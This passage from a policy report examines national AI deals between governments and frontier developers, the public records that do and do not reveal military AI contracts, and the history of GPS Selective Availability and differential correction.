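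That deal, announced in May 2025, is for a 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology group, builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it with Nvidia chips, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that, at full capacity, this first phase would need nearly triple the electricity that all the UAE's existing data centres consume.

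The United States attached conditions. The campus's computing resources "are reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. The two governments also agreed to tighten the checks on who may use the machines. An Emirati cloud company could presumably win approval, but the Emirati government can't use the campus however it likes.

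The UAE also agreed to pay for AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as its own. ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* quotes a post describing this condition by David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* promises continued compliance checks but does not link these chips to Stargate.

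The benefit to ordinary residents is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for its entire population. But OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which could mean little more than letting people open an account.

A government that signs a national deal may get its own version of the developer's model. Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (February 2026) that OpenAI and G42 were tuning ChatGPT for the Emirati government. The version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. If so, Emirati officials could get more natural Arabic than users of the standard ChatGPT, but less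 complete answers about politics.

The war with Iran has since changed the building plans. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners now want many smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences around them. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Splitting up the site would also make it less suited to large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

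OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that phase as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company who said work had never stopped. Late that month, The National wrote that it was unclear how far construction had progressed and that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned.

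### OpenAI for Germany

OpenAI's German arrangement is for civil servants and researchers, and it relies more on local staff and local law. OpenAI (2025) announced with the German software company SAP that OpenAI's models would reach the public sector through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips.

Delos has German data centres and security-checked German staff, and it operates under German law, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance*, a text from a company that moves customers onto the service. American law can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Using a German operator somewhat reduces the risk that a US court could obtain German government records, such as Bavarian tax files.

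The deal does much less to protect the supply of AI, because the cloud software and the models both come from American companies. The announcement leaves open whether copies of OpenAI's weights would sit in Delos's data centres, and whether German staff could keep a model running if OpenAI withdrew it. The partners planned to launch the service in 2026. By October other companies were offering to move customers' mailboxes to Delos, but that doesn't show that the OpenAI service had opened.

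SAP also sells an alternative. In June, SAP (2026) said that Germany's information-security agency had authorised SAP's own cloud, which is separate from Delos, to process information at the country's lowest classification grade, though full approval was still to come. *SAP EU AI Cloud*, an article on a German technology site, describes another SAP product, which offers models from the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. A German ministry that distrusts American suppliers can therefore stay with SAP and switch to a non-American model, though that model might be weaker.

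### Britain's memoranda

Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, signed legally non-binding memoranda with three AI developers in 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore AI for public services and to continue research on AI's risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) sets a goal of "sovereign AI in the UK". It defines this as Britain continuing to do critical research and taking part in the technology's development, which a country could do while renting every model it uses.

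The agreement with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, goes further on access. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives British scientists priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers, gets "priority technical access" to frontier models. The memorandum doesn't specify how early either group gets access, or ahead of whom. It lasts 36 months and doesn't commit either side to spending money.

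The known results may be useful, but any government with a budget could commission something similar. UK officials sort replies to public consultations with a tool called Consult, which uses GPT-4o, a model OpenAI sold publicly, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Anthropic agreed to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work.

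Memorandums with Anthropic did not prevent Britain and Australia from losing access to the company's best models in June. The Australian Government (2026) had published its memorandum ten weeks earlier. By August, British officials were calculating what a longer loss would cost the economy, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a Financial Times report. One government source thought that even a few weeks without a new model would do damage.

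The UK government has put £1.1 billion into computing equipment and £500 million into a fund for domestic AI. The company Cosine is developing a model that its partner Telefónica Tech calls "Britain's first sovereign frontier AI model" in techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*. Telefónica Tech hopes to sell the model, and its description doesn't cover how the model performs.

### Saudi Arabia as landlord

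HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received permission to buy chips on the same day as G42, in the same quantity and on the same terms. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) treats the sales as part of an American policy of "Compute Diplomacy".

In HUMAIN's main arrangement with a developer, unlike in the others, the developer is the customer. xAI is to be the first tenant of a Saudi data centre of roughly 500 megawatts, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. The kingdom would supply buildings, power and chips, and xAI would use them. HUMAIN planned to deploy about 600,000 Nvidia chips across its projects. The November 2025 permission covered roughly 6 per cent of them, and HUMAIN needs further approvals from the Commerce Department for the rest.

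Hosting xAI's computers doesn't entitle Saudi Arabia to a copy of Grok. The kingdom has some influence over xAI because it could evict the company, but it would then be left with chips and no frontier model.

### France buys from a French company

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The agreement gives the armed forces and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission access to Mistral's models, software and engineers. The ministry said the systems would run on French infrastructure to keep control of its data and technology.

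Mistral is subject to French law, so the US Commerce Department would find it much harder to stop the service with a letter. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep running one of those whatever happened to the company. The ministry would still depend on American chips, because Mistral uses Nvidia's. But the United States can more easily refuse to sell new chips than switch off chips already installed in France.

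A government can still have disputes with a domestic supplier. The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic, a US company, ended in a ban and two lawsuits. Buying from a French company removes a foreign government from the arrangement, but the ministry still has to agree with Mistral on what the company's models may do.

### The five cases compared

In the table, "unknown" means that the published texts don't settle the point.

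| Deal | Who owns the hardware? | Who holds the weights? | Who can switch the service off? | Is the model the public one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Unknown; G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it | Unknown | Unknown | Yes for residents, subject to local law; a tuned version was planned for the government |
| OpenAI for Germany | Delos Cloud, apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
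| British memoranda | No hardware promised | The developers; no transfer promised | Unknown; depends on separate contracts | Yes for Consult; otherwise mostly unknown |
| HUMAIN and xAI | HUMAIN, apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| France and Mistral | Unknown; located in France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Reasonable guesses can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI probably keeps control of its weights in Abu Dhabi, since it helps operate the cluster and would probably have announced giving them away. The US government could also try to stop any of the first four services by sending the American developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. But these guesses are about the most important terms in the deals, and citizens of the countries involved can't check them.

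### Do these deals provide a frontier capability that others lack?

The best candidate for government-only access is the British institute's priority access to Google DeepMind's models. If Google shares a model before release, a few British officials can use it before the public can. But they use it for testing, and their advantage ends when the model is released. A laboratory in Leeds would have the same kind of temporary lead if it got a genetics tool before its rival in Toronto.

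The Emirati version of ChatGPT would have weights that nobody else could use. Based on the available description, its extra training concerns dialect and permitted content, and would not make it better at mathematics or finding software flaws. France may have a special model on its military networks, but Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones, so France is more likely to have given up some capability in exchange for control.

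The Emirati state oil company, ADNOC, is a stronger example. *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that ADNOC and its partners built a language model with 70 billion weights that draws on more than 50 years of the company's data. On 2 November 2026 ADNOC also agreed with OpenAI and G42 to use frontier models for planning oil fields. It expects work that took months to take a few hours, but it has published no independent test of this. Rival oil companies can't reproduce ADNOC's own model by subscribing to ChatGPT because they lack its drilling data, which ADNOC had before it signed anything with OpenAI.

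### Does a deal make a country more or less dependent?

Supporters of these deals can fairly say that a country without frontier developers will depend on someone else's, so it should get the best terms it can. Privacy is the most convincing benefit. India's computer emergency team has limited its use of Anthropic's Mythos to small experiments, partly because the model runs on servers the team doesn't control. A service hosted in a national data centre and run by vetted local staff would address much of that concern.

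Keeping services running is a weaker argument for local data centres. If an undersea cable breaks, local machines can still run a model that is stored on them. But a data centre is a fixed target. Stan reported in September that services from the two damaged Amazon sites were still disrupted six months after the strikes. A country with dangerous neighbours might be safer keeping copies of its data in several places abroad.

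A deal may also give a country bargaining power. The UAE has cheap electricity and plenty of money, and an investment company backed by G42 owns part of OpenAI. If OpenAI pulled out of Abu Dhabi, it would lose computing capacity and annoy an investor. Few countries have that much to offer. Britain's memoranda give it almost no leverage, because either side can withdraw without penalty.

Critics worry most about how dependent a country will be after several years of use. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argues that Britain can't rely on its allies and needs to develop more of the technology itself. OpenAI wants its German service to be built directly into existing work such as records management. If it succeeds, thousands of offices will have built their routines around one company's models. The Pentagon took more than six months to remove Claude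 from its classified systems, even with OpenAI, Google and xAI ready to replace it. A regional government in Germany would have fewer engineers and less money to make a similar change.

National versions may also make a country easier to cut off. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from Americans too, which gave the US government a reason to end the suspension quickly. The US government would not have that reason if the developer shut off a service that ran in a separate data centre for a single foreign government, because American customers could keep using theirs.

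A government can reduce this risk without giving up the better model. It could own some of its machines and keep a model with published weights installed and tested on them as a backup for services that must not stop. Telefónica Tech similarly advises departments to decide where control matters most instead of making every system sovereign. The health ministry's backup might misfile more letters than the American model did, but it would let the ministry keep sorting them on Tuesday morning.

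## What can outsiders find out about these deployments?

Citizens of a country with a national AI deal often can't find out who holds the model's weights. The United States publishes more, and a patient reader can usually learn that an agency has an agreement with a developer, when it began and how much money the government has committed. It is much harder to learn which model the agency received, what the contract forbids or what staff do with the model.

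| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award notice | Supplier, maximum value, money committed at signing | Terms, choice of model, later spending | Around the day of the award |
| Spending database | Money committed so far, changes to the end date | Terms, classified contracts | Usually about three months later for defence |
| Freedom-of-information request | The contract itself | Whatever the agency redacts | Months or years later |
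| Agency's list of AI uses | What civilian agencies use AI for | Defence and intelligence uses | Once a year |
| Security-authorisation listing | That a service may hold government data | Who uses it, and for what | When the service passes its review |
| Court filing | Sworn statements and internal emails | Anything outside the dispute | Only if somebody sues |
| Letter from Congress | What lawmakers say they haven't been told | The answers, unless someone publishes them | Weeks or months after the event |
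| System card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) | How the public model performed | Usually, any government version | With the public release |
| Job advertisement | Skills and clearances a company wants | Whether the work went ahead | Sometimes before the work starts |
| Leak | Terms that nobody meant to publish | Context, and often the source's name | Unpredictably |

### OpenAI's agreement in the public record

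OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon is a good test of these sources because it appears in several of them. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes it in one short paragraph, which says that OpenAI will develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", mostly in the Washington area, by July 2026. It also lists the agreement's $200 million value and the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon committed at signing.

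The same page gives more detail about a much smaller contract, a $14 million quantum-sensing project at Georgia Tech. The Navy listed eleven places where the work would be done, with the percentage at each, and cited the law that let it skip competition. The OpenAI paragraph doesn't mention whether anyone else competed.

Breaking Defense noted the short schedule, contrasting the agreement with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread a huge headline sum over many years. Nine months later the spending record showed only one more dollar, although a reader could reasonably have expected heavy spending within twelve months.

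HigherGov, a commercial site that copies federal contract data, lists the agreement as "worth up to $1,999,999". The $200 million figure appears only in a copy of the original notice further down the page. The entry also lists Las Vegas as the place of work, although its description places the work in the Washington area. It lists the agreement as "competed" but the number of bidders as "not applicable". These oddities may be clerical, but they are a reason not to rely on a single field.

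The Pentagon could have paid OpenAI for its classified work through a cloud company's contract or a classified one, so the single extra dollar doesn't mean OpenAI was doing that work for nothing.

### Why so much spending is hard to find

Somebody who looked for OpenAI's agreement on USAspending.gov, the government's official spending website, might not have found it, because it is an other transaction agreement and agencies often leave those off the site. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026) is Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It reports that $77.5 billion of the other transaction agreements the Pentagon entered in SAM.gov, a separate procurement database, from 2021 to 2025 never appeared on USAspending.gov.

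The gap results partly from unclear law. The 2006 act that created the spending site neither includes these agreements in its list of awards nor excludes them. The Treasury told GAO that agencies should not report them, while the White House budget office said it advised agencies to decide based on the type of funding each agreement most resembles.

Searching federal contracts has also become less convenient. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the government began redirecting users of its older procurement database to SAM.gov in late February 2026. SAM.gov requires a government login account and limits automated searches, which journalists use to scan thousands of contracts at once.

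Poulson's main example is OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, signed in October 2025. When Poulson wrote about it the following March, the only earlier discussion he could find was a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company. The agreement was also too small for the Pentagon's daily award notices, which cover contracts of at least $7.5 million.

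HigherGov's entry for this agreement, *HB00012690001*, describes the work only as "AI platform training", which could mean training a model or teaching staff to use one. Teaching staff is more likely, because the entry's product code, U012, belongs to the federal category for education and training.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, but the two have traditionally shared a commander. The record shows who paid OpenAI, but not whether anyone at the NSA attended the training.

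Subcontracts are even harder to trace, which matters because Anthropic first reached defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. GAO estimated that about 70 per cent of awards in one group of small-business research programmes involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 per cent of the awards it reviewed had any subcontract information on the official site. Some of the published information is wrong. Arkin mentions a subaward of $1 quintillion, and Poulson reports that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI to expose a weakness in the system. Both were still there when Poulson wrote.

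The Brennan Center, a legal think tank that wants tighter rules on military AI, found further gaps in the public records. About half of the Pentagon's other transaction agreements go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). The records sometimes omit a consortium's members or how they divide the money. When an agency buys through a reseller, the entry may not name the company that developed the technology. Classified contracts don't appear at all, and the government has removed some entries after publishing them, including contracts for drone and satellite surveillance.

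These agreements can also be hard to see before the Pentagon signs them. Infobae, relaying an investigation by Wired, describes an online marketplace called Tradewinds where companies pitch AI products to the Pentagon in videos of up to five minutes. Only people with a government or military email address can browse it. Officials who like a product can skip much of the usual competition and have sometimes signed a contract in less than a week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part, but none has confirmed that it won its current agreement this way.

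Congress may not hear about the agreements in advance either. According to Infobae, the Pentagon can commit up to $500 million to a single "other transaction" agreement without notifying Congress. The four developers' 2025 agreements each fell below that threshold.

### What a lawsuit added

An outsider has to request the contract under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but they often take much longer. The journalist Joseph Cox asked the Navy for a copy of a contract with Scale AI, and the Navy referred him to the defence secretary's office. That office received his request on 6 December 2024, so its response was due on 7 January 2025. *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064* (Cox, 2024) shows that the office later moved its estimated response date to 23 April 2025.

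Some people who request records go to court to get them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the NSA, the Pentagon and the office that coordinates US intelligence in April 2024. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the ACLU asked a judge to order the agencies to release records on how the NSA uses AI and how this affects Americans' civil rights.

The Intercept also had to sue, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept published its findings in September 2026, nearly 15 months after OpenAI won its agreement. The government had released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on all four developers.

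The papers revealed much more than the award notices. They showed that the developers would advise the Pentagon and forecast the risks of future models, and that OpenAI could place engineers with military commands. All four agreements also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

**The government's redactions** include the descriptions of deliverables that the two sides added later and the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. When The Intercept published its report, the government still had not released the other companies' agreements for classified networks.

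Outsiders can't tell from the section title "System Oversight" who oversees whom. The section might let OpenAI inspect records of how soldiers use its model, or it might let the Pentagon supervise OpenAI's engineers.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' promises about autonomous weapons, since the companies had already agreed to work on "autonomous systems". The phrase is a good reason to ask questions, but it could describe a supply drone or software that carries out office tasks. The contracts show only what the companies agreed to do, so a reader can't tell whether they did it.

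Readers also have to check which version of a document they have and whether reported dates are correct. For example, the pages calling for "minimal refusal rates" that The Intercept received may have been only a draft. The Intercept also dates all four agreements to July 2025, but the Pentagon's notice shows that OpenAI won its agreement in June.

### Court cases, company statements and leaks

Anthropic's lawsuit in California revealed, among other things, how little Anthropic could see of what agencies did with Claude Gov. No contract database would contain that information. Court evidence is relatively reliable because people can be punished for lying to a court, and the other side has a motive to find mistakes. But neither side had to list the missions that used Claude, because the judge didn't need to know. OpenAI and Google haven't had a similar dispute with the Pentagon, so outsiders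 know less about how their models run on classified networks.

OpenAI has published parts of its contract with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI, one clause states the Pentagon's understanding that the agreement prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. The excerpts are more useful than a spokesperson's summary, but OpenAI chose them. The word "deliberate" also matters. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign official's contacts and the results include Americans, the clause might not apply, because nobody set out to track them. The rest of the contract may deal with such cases, but the public can't read it.

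Leaks can fill gaps like this, though often only partly. When the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements in May 2026, an unnamed person told reporters that one company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The agreement reportedly also required the Pentagon to respect constitutional rights. The article doesn't name the company. It could be OpenAI, which had said it secured similar assurances, or another supplier that negotiated the same protection.

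The Decoder wrote in *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* that the other seven companies "presumably accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI". That is a reasonable guess, since the Pentagon prefers uniform terms, but nobody has published the eight contracts. Newsmax reported that OpenAI confirmed its agreement was the one it had announced in early March, so the March and May announcements should not be counted as two OpenAI deals.

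The remaining sources mostly provide indirect evidence. Anthropic announced Claude Gov without publishing any test results, so its system cards for commercial models are only a rough guide to what agencies have. A security authorisation shows only that an agency is allowed to use a service. If a developer advertises for an engineer who has a top-secret clearance and can install models on computers with no internet connection, it probably plans to work on classified networks, though it may only be preparing a bid, which it could lose.

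### The legal exemptions

US civilian agencies have to publish yearly lists of how they use AI, so a citizen can look up how a civilian department uses a chatbot to answer letters. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish these lists, so the Army's use of a chatbot to plan an operation would not be listed. The White House rules for the lists also exempt national-security systems at every agency.

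President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security created a separate set of rules for these systems. Agencies must keep a list of "high-impact" uses, such as tracking someone for military action by biometric data alone. But Toh and Ayoub point out that agencies don't have to show the list to Congress or the public. Each agency's AI officials report to its head every year, and the agency has to publish the reports only to the "greatest extent practicable". These officials can also waive the safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waiver indefinitely. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

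Freedom-of-information law has exemptions for classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information. The commercial exemption makes sense for a developer's prices, which would help its competitors, but it is harder to justify for information about how a product affects the public. Toh and Ayoub report that companies selling to police and intelligence agencies have used intellectual-property law and confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold details of surveillance technology.

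The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it doesn't apply to AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act still covers a system that a French developer sells to both hospitals and the army, but not a version adapted for the army alone. Outsiders therefore learn least from the Act about the systems most likely to differ from the public ones.

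California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires some disclosures that federal law does not. The largest developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. They must also send the state's emergency-services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

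The Act reveals less about government use. A retrained government version might count as "substantially modified" and so require a report, but the developer may remove trade secrets and national-security information from it. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The summaries about internal use go to state officials, but residents can't get them through a public-records request. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

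### Who can see more than the public?

Even the developer may see very little of how its model is used once it is on a classified network. Dario Amodei, for example, didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. OpenAI may know more about some uses because its engineers can work alongside military units, but an engineer at one headquarters won't see how officers use the model at another.

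The Pentagon doesn't always fully understand its suppliers' software either. Toh and Ayoub cite a September 2025 Army memo about a battlefield communications system developed by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The memo warned that the Army could not control what users did or saw in the system, which left the system open to spies and outside attackers. The Army said it fixed the problems immediately. In 2022, a Pentagon review found that contractors often left basic details of their algorithms out of the forms used to vet them, and that the department lacked the people and tools to check the algorithms itself.

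Government auditors can sometimes examine material that the public can't, but they need time and staff. The Pentagon office that oversees the testing of major weapons is responsible for 268 systems, some of which rely heavily on AI. Hegseth cut its staff by half and ended its use of contractors. Auditors also need the right information. If a developer keeps its test methods secret, for example, an auditor may be able to confirm that someone ran a test but not that it was any good.

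Congress has the legal power to demand answers, but individual members often have trouble getting them. In her letter of 6 July 2026, Senator Warren asked Hegseth ten sets of questions about the agreements for classified networks. She asked about the contract terms and how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different companies' models, which could help show whether a government version is better than its rivals. According to Warren, earlier requests from Congress had revealed nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

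In her letter, Senator Warren asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as practicable. An answer to a senator doesn't automatically become public, and the Pentagon can give classified information to the committees that oversee it. Congress may therefore know more than the letter suggests, and outsiders can't judge congressional oversight by published replies alone.

Lawmakers now get some useful information about autonomous weapons that the public doesn't automatically receive. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops or uses them, but it allows waivers. In 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had ever needed such a review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true. Since 2025 it has had to tell the defence committees in Congress when it waives the policy, which weapons the waiver covers, why it was necessary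 and how long it lasts.

### Proposals for disclosure and the security case against them

The simplest proposal is to list other transaction agreements on USAspending.gov. GAO has suggested this to Congress, and the U.S. Senate's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* (2025) would require it. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, introduced the bill with bipartisan support. The security argument against this is weak, because the Pentagon already enters many of these agreements in another public database, where a foreign intelligence service could create an account. The change would help ordinary readers find the spending, but it wouldn't tell them what a model is allowed to do.

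Toh and Ayoub want agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI systems, with links to the contracts and an account of how they manage the risks. They accept that some information is too sensitive to publish, especially if it could reveal how an agency gathers intelligence.

It can be hard to decide what an agency can safely disclose. Suppose an intelligence agency publishes that it uses a language model to choose which intercepted messages its analysts read first. An adversary would learn little it wouldn't have guessed. But if the agency also names the model, an adversary who can subscribe to the commercial version can test thousands of messages until it learns which wording gets a low priority. The agency could avoid this by describing the task and the human checks publicly, and naming the model only to auditors and Congress.

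Test results pose a similar problem. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven's image-recognition tools, which are different from the language models now connected to the system. In good conditions, the tools correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. In snow, the tools' accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Taxpayers have good reason to want these figures before the Pentagon spends more on the system, but an enemy could also use them to decide when to move its tanks.

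One compromise is for the Pentagon to publish how it tested a system and whether the system met the required standard, while sending the detailed scores to Congress. Another is to publish the scores after fixing any weakness they reveal. Both work only if someone outside the Pentagon can understand the results. The AWARE Act, a bill by Senator Peter Welch, would require annual reports to Congress on the risks of military AI. Toh and Ayoub also want Congress to hire more technical experts, so that it doesn't have to ask vendors to explain the systems they sell.

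The case for publishing is strongest for the contract terms that limit surveillance of Americans. Publishing a term that stops the Pentagon from searching Americans' location records wouldn't reveal an intelligence source or a weakness in a weapon. OpenAI has published part of its own version, and no one has shown that this caused harm. The Pentagon may worry that other suppliers would read the terms and demand the same ones, but that would weaken its bargaining position without weakening the country's defences.

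The redacted oversight section is a harder case because it may explain how OpenAI detects misuse, and publishing it in full could then help a spy inside the Pentagon avoid detection. But the government could reveal whether OpenAI can block a request, who reviews disputed uses and whether anyone outside the Pentagon sees the results, without explaining how the monitoring software works.

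## What became of GPS accuracy and satellite imagery once reserved for governments?

Long before frontier AI models existed, the US government kept the better version of some technologies for itself. For most of the 1990s, it broadcast GPS signals in two grades, an accurate one for its armed forces and a less accurate one for everyone else. It also limited the sharpness of the satellite images American companies could sell. It has since ended the first restriction and relaxed most of the second. But during the 2026 war with Iran, American companies began to withhold images of the Middle East, partly at the government's request.

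### How the Pentagon degraded GPS

The Pentagon built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for military navigation. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It then combines the distances to at least four satellites to find its position. Light travels 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by that much, the calculated distance will be wrong by 30 metres.

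The Pentagon used a feature called Selective Availability to keep enemies from getting the full accuracy of GPS. The feature made the satellites' clocks slightly wrong and altered the orbital information they broadcast. Military receivers had keys that undid the changes. The errors kept shifting, so civilians could not quickly average them out, according to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government document from 2000. A civilian reading was within about 100 metres of the true position 95 per cent of the time.

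The Pentagon began degrading the civilian signal on 25 March 1990 and stopped about six months later, during the build-up to the Gulf War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* explains that many American soldiers were carrying commercial receivers they had bought themselves or their families had sent, so degrading the signal would have misled them too. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) reports that the Pentagon also bought more than 10,000 civilian-signal receivers during the war. The Pentagon resumed degrading the signal on 1 July 1991.

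### Subtracting the error

Civilians could get around Selective Availability without a secret key by using differential GPS, which needs a receiver at a precisely surveyed location.

A receiver beside a harbour might give a position 60 metres too far east and 80 metres too far north, a total error of √(60² + 80²), or 100 metres. The operators know the receiver's true position, so they calculate both errors and broadcast them by radio. A ferry ten kilometres away is using the same satellites, with the same false clock signals, so its reading is wrong by nearly the same amount, say 62 metres east and 77 metres north. The ferry's receiver subtracts the broadcast errors, which leaves its position 2 metres too far east and 3 metres too far south, an error of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 metres.

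In practice, stations send a correction for the distance to each satellite, because two receivers may not be using the same set of satellites. If the true distance to one satellite is 21,000,000 metres and the station's receiver measures 21,000,045, every receiver nearby should subtract 45 metres from its own measured distance to that satellite. Some error remains because the signals reach each receiver through slightly different air, and because the satellites' false clock readings keep changing while the correction is in transit, so the method works best near a station.

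The table compares the accuracy of the signals. The second and third figures come from the National Research Council's part of the 1995 study, the 20-metre prediction comes from the official page *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, and the last figure comes from the talking points.

| Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civilian, degraded | About 100 m |
| Military | About 21 m |
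| Civilian, not degraded | About 30 m (1995 estimate) or 20 m (2000 prediction) |
| Civilian with differential correction | 1 to 7 m |

*A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) gave a slightly more cautious figure for corrected signals, 5 to 10 metres or less. By either figure, a fishing boat near a correction station could get a more accurate position than a soldier using a military receiver without correction.

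The government supplied many of these corrections itself. The Coast Guard ran stations for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was developing a system for aircraft. Two agencies outside the Pentagon were therefore spending money partly to remove an error that the Pentagon had added deliberately. The agencies also wanted to warn users about faulty satellites and provide more accurate positions than GPS can alone, so both systems continued after the degradation ended.

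Defence officials argued that Selective Availability was still useful because an enemy would find the plain civilian signal easier to use than differential corrections, and US forces could jam or destroy any station broadcasting corrections near a battlefield. The National Research Council's committee disagreed. It reasoned that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station, possibly one that was hard to detect. Russia's GLONASS satellites already broadcast an undegraded signal of similar quality, and a weapon that lands within 100 metres of its target can still do a lot of damage. The committee recommended setting the degradation to zero immediately and jamming all useful signals in the area of a conflict.

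### The end of Selective Availability

The Pentagon took five years to follow this advice. In 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to end the degradation by 2006, and the military began its own review in December 1998. On 1 May 2000 Clinton said civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately (Clinton 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). The change reached every GPS satellite a few minutes after midnight, Eastern time, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability*.

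Arthur Money, the assistant defence secretary who explained the decision at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), said the Pentagon had waited until it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without affecting everyone else. He said a final test early that year had convinced the Pentagon that it could. He would not describe the method, but said that if the military used it in the Balkans, people in Berlin and Athens would have no problem.

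Reporters suspected other motives. An international conference on radio frequencies was starting the following week, and Clinton's presidency was nearly over. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported a theory that the decision was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign. Politics may have affected the date, but Money's explanation fits both the committee's advice and the deadline Clinton had set four years earlier.

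Commercial demand made the restriction harder to keep. More than four million GPS receivers were in use by 2000, and manufacturers wanted better accuracy from a single receiver because it would help them sell more. Pace and colleagues had also warned that other countries would build alternatives if the United States seemed an unreliable steward of GPS. At the 2000 briefing, an official said foreign systems were "not really a driver" of the decision. Europe and China later built their own systems.

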